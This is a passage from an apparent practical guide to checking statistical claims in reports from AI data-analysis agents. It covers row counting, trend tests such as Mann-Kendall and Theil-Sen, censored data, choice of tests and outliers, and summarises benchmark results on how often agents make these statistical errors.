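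The reader should therefore count the rows in the file, the rows left after each filter and join, and the rows that entered the test, and find the reason for every drop. If the missing records can't be recovered, a worst-case calculation shows how much they could change the result. In sentence 4 of the made-up report, churn was 26% without training and 14% with it, and the log records 70 departures among 500 trained customers. Suppose the training records list 560 customers, so 60 are missing from the analysis. They may well be customers who left, because some companies delete closed accounts. If all 60 left, churn among trained customers was 130 / 560, or 23%, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to about 3. If 100 customers were missing and all of them left, churn was 170 / 600, or 28%, which is higher than the rate without training.

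### Whether agents notice these faults

*How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) has the most direct test of whether models notice duplicate rows. Wolff and Hulsebos copied random rows within tables and asked Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 for sums and averages, without letting them run code. The models mentioned the duplicates in 6–27% of their answers, and Llama 3.1's accuracy on sums fell from 41% to 20%. In a similar test with missing values, the models mentioned the problem 44–60% of the time. These models are small and now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. But duplicates may remain harder to notice than missing values, because finding a duplicate requires comparing rows, while a blank is visible in its own row.

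Models can mishandle faulty data even when they can run code. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a Python tool and told them to watch for five kinds of fault. OpenAI's o4-mini answered every question correctly on clean tables, but only 50.9% when values were missing and 41.1% when entries contradicted each other, such as a taxi ride that ends before it starts. The models often applied a generic routine, such as dropping every row with a blank, without identifying the fault. Sometimes the right step was to recover the value, for example by computing a missing body-mass index from height and weight. o4-mini scored 44.8% on problems that required recovering or replacing a value, compared with 67.6% on those that required dropping rows.

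*TabularMath* (2025) also found contradictions harder for models than missing information. It reports that models given a general warning about faulty inputs struggled to both detect the faulty problems and stay accurate on the sound ones.

Newer models do well when a question points to the fault. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in public datasets and tested six models in September, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions correctly. To create one of the faults, an undocumented missing-value code, the researchers moved rows with extreme outcomes into a category with a neutral name. But the technical version of the question stated that one label stood for missing values and asked which one.

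GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 85.5% and 82.9% on those questions. KDnuggets used the same two models, and every run on the height question dropped the 226 blanks and analyzed the rest. In its run on the sales file, which contained all the duplicates, the agent called the data "clear". Two small files are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they suggest that an agent able to find a fault may still not look for it. Neither Gu and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues planted duplicate rows, so their scores don't show how often a current agent would catch the doubled customers behind sentence 2.

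Joins are probably the first thing to check. When Lei and colleagues had agents build data pipelines in 2025, the most errors arose in the stage that combined tables and applied business rules, and the fewest in the stage that cleaned the incoming tables.

In 2026 Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, asked whether agents fail to mention such problems because they can't find them or because nothing in their routine asks. Their benchmark has ten families of data-preparation tasks with hidden hazards, such as an incomplete source, and it scores caveats separately from correct values. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on its own and inside a four-step routine:

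1. **Plan.** The model reads the request and writes down the goals, the files it may need and the topics that the answer should cover.
2. **Run.** The agent does the work as usual, with the plan in its instructions.
3. **Verify.** The model reviews the answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. **Resolve.** If the review fails, the agent tries again with corrections or flags the task for a person.

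The routine raised the share of relevant hazards that Haiku mentioned from 0.738 to 0.898 overall, and from 0.571 to 0.739 for hazards that the request hadn't hinted at. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the routine, reached 0.852 overall. Haiku's average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of that gain to planning and only 6% to the review and retry. Most of the rest came from accepting answers that Haiku had wrapped in the wrong format, which is unrelated to noticing faults.

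The routine didn't help the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers didn't try it on a stronger model than Haiku. They detected caveats by matching keywords, which can miss a caveat with unusual wording or count one with no substance. The hazards they tested didn't include duplicate rows. Even with the routine, Haiku failed to mention about a quarter of the hazards that nobody had hinted at, so the reader still has to count the rows.

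The results support giving the agent instructions about rows before it starts. A manager can ask it to state what one row represents in every table, report the row count after each join and filter, and say how many rows entered each test. *Neurodata Without Boredom* suggests also supplying expected statistics for the dataset. An agent told to expect 100 customers in the comparison has a reason to stop when its table has 200 rows.

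## Testing a claimed trend

Sentence 1 of the made-up report, "Response times have climbed steadily for six months", comes with no test. It makes two claims. One is that the climb was steady over the recorded months, which is false. The monthly means are 100, 104, 98, 107, 103 and 110 minutes, so two of the five month-to-month changes were falls. Checking this kind of claim doesn't require a p-value, whether the claim is true or false. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) reports a ratio that fell across all ten of its successive snapshots, and treats this as a descriptive fact that needs no p-value.

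The other claim is that response times are climbing, meaning that later months are higher because of something other than month-to-month noise. An agent might support this by comparing the first month with the last, which gives a 10% rise but ignores the other four months. Choosing different months can change the result a lot. Response times fell by 1% from the second month to the fifth and rose by 12% from the third to the sixth. Even if the months were in random order, there would be a 50% chance that the last was higher than the first.

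### The slope test

The most common test fits a straight line through all the points:

response time = a + b × month + error

The slope, b, is the average change per month. Least squares, the usual fitting method, gives b = 1.6 minutes a month for these six means. The scatter of the means around the line gives the slope a standard error of 0.87, so t = 1.6 / 0.87 ≈ 1.85. With four degrees of freedom (six points minus the two numbers that define the line), p ≈ 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.8 minutes a month to a rise of 4.0.

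The test assumes that any trend is a straight line, that the errors are independent and have the same spread throughout the series, and, because the series is short, that the errors are roughly normally distributed. Gilbert warns in *Statistical Methods for Environmental Pollution Monitoring* that seasonal cycles or correlated errors can produce a significant slope when the true slope is zero.

An agent can also get a much smaller p-value by running the test on individual tickets. Suppose the desk handles 1,000 tickets a month, and response times within a month have a standard deviation of 60 minutes. The slope is still 1.6, but the standard error falls to about 0.45 and p to 0.0004. This test assumes that the 6,000 tickets are independent, but tickets from the same month share staffing, outages and holidays. The result shows that the months differed, which can happen without a trend. A claim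 about change from month to month has only six observations behind it, so the log should show a test with four degrees of freedom, not 5,998.

### The Mann-Kendall test and the Theil-Sen slope

The Mann-Kendall test doesn't require a straight line or normal errors, because it uses only the order of the values. PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, sets out the steps:

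1. List the values in time order.
2. Compare every value with every later one. Score +1 if the later value is higher, −1 if it is lower and 0 if they are equal.
3. Add up the scores. The total is called S.
4. Find how often a series with no trend would give an S at least this far from zero.

Six months of data give 15 pairs. The first month, at 100, is below four of the five later months and above one. Comparing each month with the later ones in this way gives a total of 11 rising pairs and 4 falling ones, so S = 11 − 4 = 7. Kendall's tau, a correlation between −1 and 1, is S divided by the number of pairs, which here is 7/15 ≈ 0.47.

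Step 4 can be calculated exactly for a series of up to about ten values. If there is no trend, all 720 orders of six different values are equally likely, and 98 of them (13.6%) give an S of 7 or more. Doubling this to include equally strong downward trends gives p ≈ 0.27.

Longer series use a normal approximation, which needs the variance of S:

Var(S) = [n(n − 1)(2n + 5) − Σ t(t − 1)(2t + 5)] / 18

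Z = (S − 1) / √Var(S) if S is positive, or (S + 1) / √Var(S) if S is negative

Here n is the number of values, and the sum is over groups of equal values, where t is the number of values in each group. The sum is zero if no two values are equal. For the six months, Var(S) = 6 × 5 × 17 / 18 ≈ 28.3 and Z = 6 / 5.32 ≈ 1.13, which gives p ≈ 0.26. The approximation is close to the exact p-value even with only six values. In Python, SciPy's `kendalltau` function returns the exact p-value for a short series without ties.

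Whether a trend is "significant" depends on the chosen threshold, which the word alone doesn't reveal. York Site Remedy's *Mann-Kendall Trend Test Analysis* (2024) covers six measurements of a pollutant in a monitoring well, for which S was −7, the same size as for the response times. The software tested for a trend in one direction only, which gave p = 0.136. Because this was below the significance level of 0.2 that the user had set, the software reported "statistically significant evidence of a decreasing trend". A one-directional test is fair only if the analyst chose the direction before seeing the data.

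S measures only how consistently the values rise. The Theil-Sen slope estimates how fast they rise by taking the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. For the response times, those 15 slopes range from −6 to 9 minutes a month, with a median of 1.5. Outliers affect this median less than they affect the least-squares slope. If the last month's response time had been 200 minutes instead of 110, the least-squares slope would rise from 1.6 to 14.5, while the Theil-Sen slope would rise only to 2.5 and S would still be 7.

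A reader needs both the test result and the slope. *New technological trajectories and research directions in Cloud Computing Technology, 2004-2021* (Coccia and Roshani, 2022) reports both for topics in research papers. "Internet of Things" (Z = 5.1) and "artificial intelligence" (Z = 5.3) had similar test results, but the first grew by 174 papers a year and the second by 20.

### What the six months support

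Both tests leave the claimed rise well within the range of chance. The manager should replace sentence 1 with something like this:

"Mean response time was 100 minutes in the first month and 110 in the sixth, but it fell in two of the months between. Six months are too few to tell whether response times are rising (estimated change 1.5 minutes a month, p = 0.27)."

Reporting that response times are stable would be equally wrong. With six values, the Mann-Kendall test reaches p < 0.05 only if at least 14 of the 15 pairs point the same way. With four values it can't reach that level, because even an unbroken rise gives p = 2/24 ≈ 0.083. If response times really were rising by 1.6 minutes a month with this much noise, the slope test would detect the rise in six months of data only about 30% of the time. Nine months of data would increase that to just over 80%, if the noise was independent from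 month to month. So if a decision about hiring can wait three months, waiting is reasonable.

### When each month resembles the last

Both tests assume that the monthly values are independent apart from any trend. But a bad month often follows another, because a vacancy or a backlog carries over. This is called autocorrelation, and its usual measure, r, is the correlation between each value and the one before it. When values are autocorrelated, a few high months in a row at the end of a series can look like a trend.

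The effect is like that of several orders from one customer:

effective number of months = n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

With r = 0.5, 24 months count as 24 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 8 independent months. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If neighboring months have correlation r, months two apart r², months three apart r³ and so on, that variance is larger than it would be for independent months by a factor of 1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …), which equals (1 + r) / (1 − r), or 3 here. The formula is exact only for the average of a long series, but it is a good guide for slopes too. A slope test that ignored this much autocorrelation would report a trend in roughly a quarter of 24-month series with no trend.

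The modified Mann-Kendall test, by Hamed and Rao, keeps S and enlarges its variance. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, give the correction factor:

1 + [2 / (n(n − 1)(n − 2))] × Σ (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2) ρ(i)

The sum runs over every gap i from 1 to n − 1, and ρ(i) is the correlation between the ranks of values i months apart. If that correlation is 0.5 for neighboring months and halves with each further month, the factor for 24 months is 2.54. A Z of 2.5 then falls to 2.5 / √2.54 ≈ 1.57, and p rises from 0.012 to 0.12. Python's pyMannKendall package, which Coccia and Roshani used, includes this version of the test.

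In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that the corrected variance matched the true spread of tau much better than the ordinary variance did, but their series had 12,000 observations. An estimate of r from 24 months of data is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, and six months are too few to estimate r at all. So for a short series, trying several plausible values of r is safer than trusting one corrected p-value.

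Smoothing creates autocorrelation even if the original data had none. Dashboards often plot a seven-day moving average, in which each point shares six of its seven days with the next. Chen and colleagues simulated a system with no trend and found that the same tau value was at the 90th percentile when the moving window covered 5% of the series, but only at the 60th when it covered half. A moving average is useful for looking at a series, but the agent should run the test on the unsmoothed values.

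### Seasons, steps, start dates and changes in the mix

A significant result means that the values tend to rise over time, and several things besides a lasting climb can cause that.

**Seasons.** If tickets always take longer to answer in June than in January, any January-to-June report will show a rise. *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data* (Hirsch, Slack and Smith) defines the seasonal Kendall test, which avoids this by comparing January only with other Januaries, February with other Februaries and so on, then adding up the twelve S values. Two years of data give only 12 such pairs. If 10 of the 12 months were slower than a year earlier, p ≈ 0.039, assuming the months are independent. Sentence 1 covers six different calendar months, so no test can separate a seasonal effect from a trend in its data. The US Environmental Protection Agency's water-quality guidance,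 *Statistical Analysis for Monotonic Trends* (2011), cites a suggested minimum of five years of monthly data for detecting a gradual trend. That is a rule of thumb for rivers, but it shows that six months is far too short when seasons matter.

A single jump can pass a test for trend. Suppose response times were 100 minutes in each of six months, the desk changed its software, and they were 110 in each of the next six. The Mann-Kendall statistic S is 36, its variance after allowing for ties is 156, and p ≈ 0.005. The Theil-Sen slope is about 1.06 minutes a month, so a manager who projected it forward would expect another 13 minutes over the next year, even though response times have not risen since the change. A plot makes the jump obvious. If there was a known event, the agent should compare the months before it with the months after it. EPA warns against searching the data for the best place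 to put the break, since some date will always give the largest difference. Pettitt's test checks every possible date and adjusts its p-value for the search. It is one of several such tests in the R package *Non-Parametric Trend Tests and Change-Point Detection*, available on CRAN.

Real series often mix the two patterns. *Warming trend in cold season of the Yangtze River Delta* (Wei and Xu, 2018) reports a highly significant rise in annual temperature from 1960 to 2010 (Z = 4.32), at 0.26 °C per decade. But the pronounced warming began only in the late 1980s, so that rate is too high for the early decades and too low for the later ones.

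**Start dates.** The third month was the lowest of the six, and a report that began there would show a rise of 12 minutes instead of 10. An agent that tries several periods and reports the steepest trend has run several tests, like one that picks the steepest of many series, and the p-value for that trend is too small. The reader can check the log for why the agent chose the period, which may just be a default such as the last 30 days. Rerunning the test on all the available history, and then with the start moved by a month or two, shows whether the finding depends on that choice.

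An average can change because the mix of cases behind it changes. Suppose simple tickets always take 60 minutes and complex ones 140. A month with 100 of each averages 100 minutes. A month with 75 simple and 125 complex tickets averages 110, although neither kind has become slower. The agent should plot each kind separately, or recompute every month's average with the same mix. Water scientists handle a similar problem by estimating how pollution varies with river flow, then testing the remaining variation for a trend. A support desk could adjust for the number of tickets in the same way, but EPA cautions that the method is valid only if the flow itself has no trend.

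Counts need a similar check. Coccia and Roshani's topics belong to a field that grew from its first paper in 2004 to a total of 49,828 by 2021, so a topic's count would rise even if its share of the field stayed constant. A change in definition can also create an apparent trend. If the company began to include nights in its response times in month four, the later months would be higher for that reason alone. Calculating a few months under both definitions shows how large this effect is.

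### Recent periods that are not finished

KDnuggets' file of 40 orders contains a trend that comes entirely from missing data. When the user asked whether shipping was getting faster or slower, GPT-5.6 Terra said faster, with the average falling from 3.2 days in week 1 to 1.0 in week 3. Both averages are correct, but they leave out some orders, which the table adds.

| Week of order | Orders | Delivered | Not yet delivered | Average days from shipping to delivery |
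|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12 | 20% | 3.17 |
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 53% | 2.29 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 70% | 1.00 |

The file ends on January 21, which gave the week 1 orders about 17 days to arrive and the week 3 orders about three. The average leaves out slow orders from week 3 because they had not arrived by then.

Suppose a quarter of the parcels shipped each week take one day to arrive, a quarter take three days, a quarter five and a quarter seven. The true average is always four days. But if the file ends three days after a batch was shipped, only the one-day and three-day parcels have arrived, and that batch appears to average two days. The same drop in the average would appear at the end of the file whatever date it ended on.

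KDnuggets calls Terra's conclusion backwards, but the table shows only that these averages can't establish whether shipping sped up or slowed down. GPT-5.6 Luna's analysis of the same file included an unprompted warning that the improvement was an illusion. KDnuggets used Terra for quick first answers and Luna for unhurried runs, so the difference may come from how it used the models rather than from the models themselves.

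Statisticians call such unfinished records censored. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) notes that discarding them introduces significant bias. The newest groups are affected most. *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9* (2026) describes this pattern in loans, where each more recent group has more cases whose outcome is still unknown.

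The simplest correction is to give every order the same time to arrive. The agent can compute the share of orders delivered within five days of purchase, using only orders placed at least five days before the file ends. Undelivered orders stay in the denominator, so they count as slow instead of being left out.

A survival curve uses the newer orders as well. Suppose two of ten orders arrive on day 1, and the file ends when three of the others are one day old. Five orders remain under observation on day 2, and one of them arrives. The estimated share still waiting after two days is 8/10 × 4/5 = 64%. The calculation includes the three unfinished orders for day 1, when their outcome was known, and leaves them out after that. This method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, assumes that the orders left out would have arrived at the same rate as the rest. The agent can plot one curve per week and compare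 the weeks over the days that all the curves cover.

The problem could also affect sentence 1, but in the other direction. If the agent averaged only the tickets that had received a reply, it may have left out the slowest tickets of the sixth month because they were still open, and the true mean would then be above 110. The reader should count the open tickets in each month before accepting any version of the sentence.

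### How well agents judge trends

*Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about series of numbers. With a Python tool, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered 96.5% of the questions about trends correctly, but only 44% of those about abrupt changes and 46% of those about stationarity (whether a series keeps the same average and variability throughout). Its score on abrupt changes rose to 52% when it read the raw numbers without running code. A model that recognizes trends easily may therefore still miss an abrupt change that looks like a trend.

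The researchers also used a language model to look for errors in the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b and a second open model, Qwen3-Next. It found that about a quarter of the answers based on code used the right general approach but the wrong specific method or threshold. In nearly all of those, the agent also misinterpreted its results. In one case, the agent measured the period of a wave by counting sign changes and missed that the pattern changed halfway through. Both models are now old, and the questions didn't require the agent to decide whether a trend was worth reporting.

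Earlier models sometimes got even the direction of a trend wrong. *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 summarize 20 line charts from the underlying data. Of the 1,083 sentences they wrote, 199 contained errors, and 22.1% of those gave the wrong direction for a trend, about 4% of all the sentences. Agents that compute a slope should rarely make that mistake now.

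There is little direct evidence on how often agents report false trends. The survey *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (2026) finds that researchers score time-series agents mainly on the final task and seldom on the quality of the work behind it. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) evaluate agents on 425 hypothesis tests, but the methods they name don't include a trend test. The InsightBench benchmark measures whether agents find trends planted in its data, which doesn't show how often they report trends that aren't there.

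The closest measurement comes from *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), in which four agents looked for signals that could predict investment returns. In data with no such signal, they reported success in 16–44% of samples, compared with 8% for a conventional regression test. Predicting returns is a different task from judging six monthly averages, so these rates don't apply to sentence 1. None of these studies gave agents short business series without a trend and counted how often they reported one. A company can run that test itself by shuffling the months of its own data and asking the agent the same question again.

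## Testing a claimed difference or association

Counting each customer once gives the test of sentence 2 in the made-up report ("Annual-plan customers spend significantly more") a sample of 100 customers and raises the p-value from 0.034 to about 0.14. The reader still has to check that the agent chose a suitable test, that the test's assumptions hold and that the agent interpreted the result correctly.

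### Stating the hypothesis and choosing the test

Sentence 2 doesn't specify which quantity the agent compared. Annual customers could spend more on average but less per order, or two large accounts could create the whole difference. So the reader should write out the null hypothesis in full before opening the code: "Annual-plan and monthly-plan customers have the same mean spending per year." The type of outcome and the design of the comparison then narrow the choice of test.

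| Outcome | Comparison | Usual test | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount, such as spending | Two separate groups | Welch's t-test | Mann-Whitney test |
| Amount | The same customers twice | Paired t-test | Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Amount | Three or more separate groups | Welch's analysis of variance | Kruskal-Wallis test |
| Yes or no, such as churn | Separate groups | Chi-squared test | Fisher's exact test |
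| Yes or no | The same customers twice | McNemar's test | Its exact version |
| Two amounts | One group of customers | Pearson's correlation | Spearman's correlation |
| Time until an event | Separate groups, some still waiting | Log-rank test | Cox regression |

An agent that ignores the study design can miss a real effect. Suppose ten customers spend an average of $10 more a month after a redesign. Monthly spending has a standard deviation of $100 across customers, but the individual changes have a standard deviation of only $12. A test that treats the before and after figures as two separate groups gives p = 0.83. A paired test uses each customer's change and gives t = 10 / (12/√10) ≈ 2.64 and p ≈ 0.027.

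### Checking the assumptions

All these tests assume independent rows or pairs, which the row check covers. The older form of the t-test also assumes that both groups have the same spread. Suppose 20 annual customers spend $100 more on average than 80 monthly customers, with standard deviations of $300 and $100. The older test pools the two standard deviations and gives t = 2.50 and p = 0.014. Welch's test keeps them separate:

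t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s is each group's standard deviation and n is its size, so t = 100/68 ≈ 1.47 and p ≈ 0.16. Pooling understates the uncertainty in the average of the 20 variable customers because the 80 steady ones dominate the pooled variance. In Python, SciPy's `ttest_ind` pools unless the agent sets `equal_var=False`, while R's `t.test` uses Welch's version by default, so the same request can produce different p-values in the two languages.

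The chi-squared test relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when the expected counts are small. If four of ten customers leave one plan and none of ten leave another, the uncorrected test gives p = 0.025. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible tables directly, gives 0.087. A common rule is to use the exact test if any expected count is below five, and here two of the four expected counts are 2.

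A t-test comparing customer spending requires each group's average to be roughly normally distributed over repeated samples, but the spending itself need not be. With 50 customers per group, the averages usually meet this requirement unless a few accounts spend far more than the rest. A histogram is a better way to check for such accounts than a formal normality test, which misses serious problems in small tables and flags harmless ones in large tables.

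### Recomputing the p-value and reading the interval

A reader can recompute a p-value from the test statistic and its degrees of freedom, without the data. For sentence 2, `2 * scipy.stats.t.sf(1.5, 98)` returns 0.137. If the agent reports a different p-value for the same t, it either misreported one of them or ran a different test. Welch's test needs only the means, standard deviations and group sizes. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) used it to compare language models with people because the earlier human study had published only those summaries.

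The reader should then look at the effect size and the interval. For sentence 2, Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation within the groups, is 60/200 = 0.3. By the conventional thresholds that *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) lists, about 0.5 is medium and above 0.8 is large. A better version of the sentence, with the 95% interval from the corrected rows, would be:

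"The 50 annual-plan customers spent $60 more on average than the 50 monthly-plan customers ($560 against $500). The true difference could be anywhere from $19 less to $139 more."

The association in sentence 4 is much stronger. If the rows are complete, the customers who left were 130 of the 500 without training and 70 of the 500 with it. The chi-squared statistic is 22.5, p is about 0.000002, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 7 to 17 percentage points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but the test can't show that training caused it.

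### How one outlier can create a correlation

Suppose an agent examines ten accounts and reports that those with more users open more support tickets (r = 0.93, p = 0.0001).

| Users (x) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets (y) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 20 |

Pearson's correlation multiplies each account's distance from the average of x by its distance from the average of y, adds up the products and rescales the total:

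r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 347.5 / √(622.5 × 224.9) ≈ 0.93

The last account contributes 22.5 × 13.9 = 312.75 of the 347.5. Without it, the correlation among the other nine accounts is exactly zero.

The p-value is misleading too, because its formula assumes roughly normal scatter around the line. A shuffling test avoids that assumption. If the ticket counts were shuffled at random, the 20 would be paired with the 30 one time in ten, and about half of those arrangements would give a correlation of at least 0.93, so the p-value is about 0.05 instead of 0.0001.

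Spearman's correlation replaces each value with its rank before applying the same formula. The 30 and the 20 both become 10, only one step above the next rank, and the correlation is 0.28 (p ≈ 0.44). Both numbers would be the same if the last account had 300 users and 200 tickets.

Miao and colleagues describe an agent making this mistake with real data. The question was whether tumors with more mutations also have higher purity (the share of cancer cells in the sample). GPT-5.4 detected the outliers but ran a linear regression anyway and reported a highly significant association. Spearman's test showed no significant association.

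The rank test is the better choice if the question is whether y generally rises with x, especially if the extreme point may be an error or an unusual case. But if the 30-user account is real and the manager wants to know how many tickets large accounts will open, that account is the only relevant row, and neither test can answer the question from one account. The agent should find out why the point is extreme, report the result with and without it, and avoid claims about the empty range between 9 and 30 users.

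Rank tests also differ from tests of means when comparing groups, because they check whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Suppose nine customers on plan A spend $100 each and the tenth spends $2,000, while all ten on plan B spend $150. The plan B customer spends more in 90 of the 100 possible pairs, so spending on plan B is significantly higher by the Mann-Whitney test (p < 0.001). But the mean on plan A is $290, almost twice the $150 on plan B, although the difference in means isn't significant by Welch's test (p = 0.48). A manager interested in the typical customer should use the rank test, while one interested in total revenue should compare the means and will need more data to do so.

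### How often agents get the test right

In August 2026 Miao and colleagues published P-Bench, a set of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives the agent a research question, a description of the study and a data file, but does not name a method. The agent writes R code, then reports a p-value and whether it rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

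The researchers took the questions from published papers with public data and from teaching materials at Vanderbilt University. An automated pipeline made the answer keys by rerunning or rebuilding each original analysis on a clean machine and taking the p-value from the log. The researchers dropped claims they couldn't reproduce, and reviewers with statistical training checked every remaining task. The researchers also planted faults, such as outliers, in some datasets. There are 203 easy tasks and 222 hard ones. The hard tasks either contain such a fault or require a method that needs careful setup, such as Cox regression.

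The looser of two scores, called Raw, requires only the right decision about the null hypothesis. The stricter one, called Strict, also requires a p-value close to the reference. It converts both p-values to z-scores, the distance from zero on a normal curve that would give that p-value, and allows a gap of less than 0.5:

z(p) = Φ⁻¹(1 − p/2)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the reference p-value is 0.034 (z = 2.12), the agent has to report a p-value between about 0.009 and 0.05. The conversion matters because p-values of 0.5 and 0.6 represent nearly the same evidence, while 0.1 and 0.0000000001 represent very different evidence even though they are also about 0.1 apart.

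| Model | Easy, Raw | Easy, Strict | Hard, Raw | Hard, Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on Raw, so GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than chance on hard tasks. A model can score below 50% because unreadable answers count as wrong. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026 and has since had several successors, so current agents probably fail less often.

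Miao and colleagues built Fisher-R1, the model in the last row, by training the small open models Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B in three steps.

1. **Building tasks.** A language model drafted simulation programs for 27 statistical methods. The programs generated 8,642 tasks with known answers, some with missing values or outliers.
2. **Imitation.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through 4,611 of the tasks, checking the data and the assumptions before choosing a method. The researchers trained their model on the 3,851 solutions that passed their quality checks.
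3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempted each task eight times. The reward depended 90% on how close its p-value was to the reference and 10% on the decision.

On hard tasks, training raised the 7B model's Raw score from 37.5% to 63.4% and its Strict score from 13.2% to 30.6%. Much of the improvement came from finishing more tasks. In one run over all 425 tasks, operational failures fell from 185 to 36, while wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29. The trained model still failed 213 tasks by the Strict standard. The researchers attribute 78 of these failures to the statistical model or design it specified, including the 29 wrong methods, and 65 to how it handled faulty data. Its Strict score was 23.1% on tasks with planted faults and 57.2% on clean ones.

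Miao and colleagues report that Fisher-R1-14B outperforms GPT-5.4. Welch's test can check this claim using their means and standard deviations over three runs. On hard tasks, Fisher-R1-14B's lead in Raw score is unlikely to come from variation between runs alone (p ≈ 0.0004), but its lead in Strict score, 33.0% against 30.5%, could (p ≈ 0.14). On easy tasks, GPT-5.4 had the higher Raw score. The test accounts only for variation between runs on the same tasks.

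*StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of skills with 404 questions on 18 statistical topics. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%. Both did worst on topics that matter for checking assumptions. On questions about testing whether data fit a distribution and whether groups differ in spread, GPT-5.1 got 26 of 50 right (52%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 19 (38%). On descriptive statistics, they scored 83% and 87%. Most topics have 30 questions or fewer, so the scores for individual topics are imprecise.

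Zhu and colleagues looked for the causes of errors in 38 practical questions that DeepSeek-V3 failed and Qwen2.5-72B passed. DeepSeek-V3 chose the wrong statistical tool, or none, in 19 and misread a correct output in nine. Formatting and similar problems caused the other ten. DeepSeek-V3's score on the practical questions also depended heavily on the software around the model, rising from 53.5% in the basic setup to 85.4% in an agent framework called CrewAI. On the benchmark's 30 open-ended projects, the better of two agent systems averaged 62 out of 100. The researchers rewrote many of the 404 questions to make them harder for older models, so the scores may understate performance on ordinary questions.

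### When several tests are defensible

A p-value that differs from the reference isn't always an error. Miao and colleagues accept that several methods may suit one question, so they don't score the choice of method directly. But the Strict score still penalizes an agent whose reasonable method gives a p-value far from the reference.

One of their training tasks asks whether two groups of servers have different response times, using 200 requests with a long tail of slow ones. The answer key uses the Mann-Whitney test (p = 0.018) and labels Welch's test (p = 0.071) as naive. That is reasonable for the question as written. If the company wanted to compare mean response times, Welch's test would be more direct, and the difference would not be significant.

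The published analysis behind an answer key can also be weaker than the agent's. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, agents reanalyzed ten published studies using every combination of choices that a separate reviewing agent had rated valid. In one study, all the valid versions agreed with the published direction, but only 30% were also significant. In another, 95% agreed with the published direction, but only 3% were also significant. For three of the ten papers, the reviewing agent rated the paper's own main choice invalid. Bertran and colleagues specified in advance which quantity their agents should estimate. Even so, in their study of television news and political views, analyses that passed an audit disagreed about the direction of the effect.

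These results make the Strict score a weaker measure of error, but they don't explain away the low scores on P-Bench. Fisher-R1's failures included many mishandled data faults and unfinished analyses, which are errors whichever test is used. The Raw score is also unaffected by differences between p-values on the same side of 0.05.

A reader who objects to an agent's test should name the assumption it violates or the question it fails to answer. If two suitable tests disagree, the agent should report both and explain the difference, because reporting only the smaller p-value creates a multiple-comparisons problem.

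### Treating 0.05 as a cliff

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested whether language models treat p-values just below and just above 0.05 as different kinds of evidence. They described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and asked which drug would make a new patient more likely to recover. They varied only the p-value and asked each model 100 times, in August and September 2024.

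| Model | Chose drug A at p = 0.049 | Chose drug A at p = 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 | 100 |

The evidence is almost identical in the two columns. If neither drug was favored before the trial, the probability that A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% in the first case and 97.45% in the second. Answering "cannot be determined" because the trial was too small is defensible, but the same reasoning would require that answer at p = 0.049 too.

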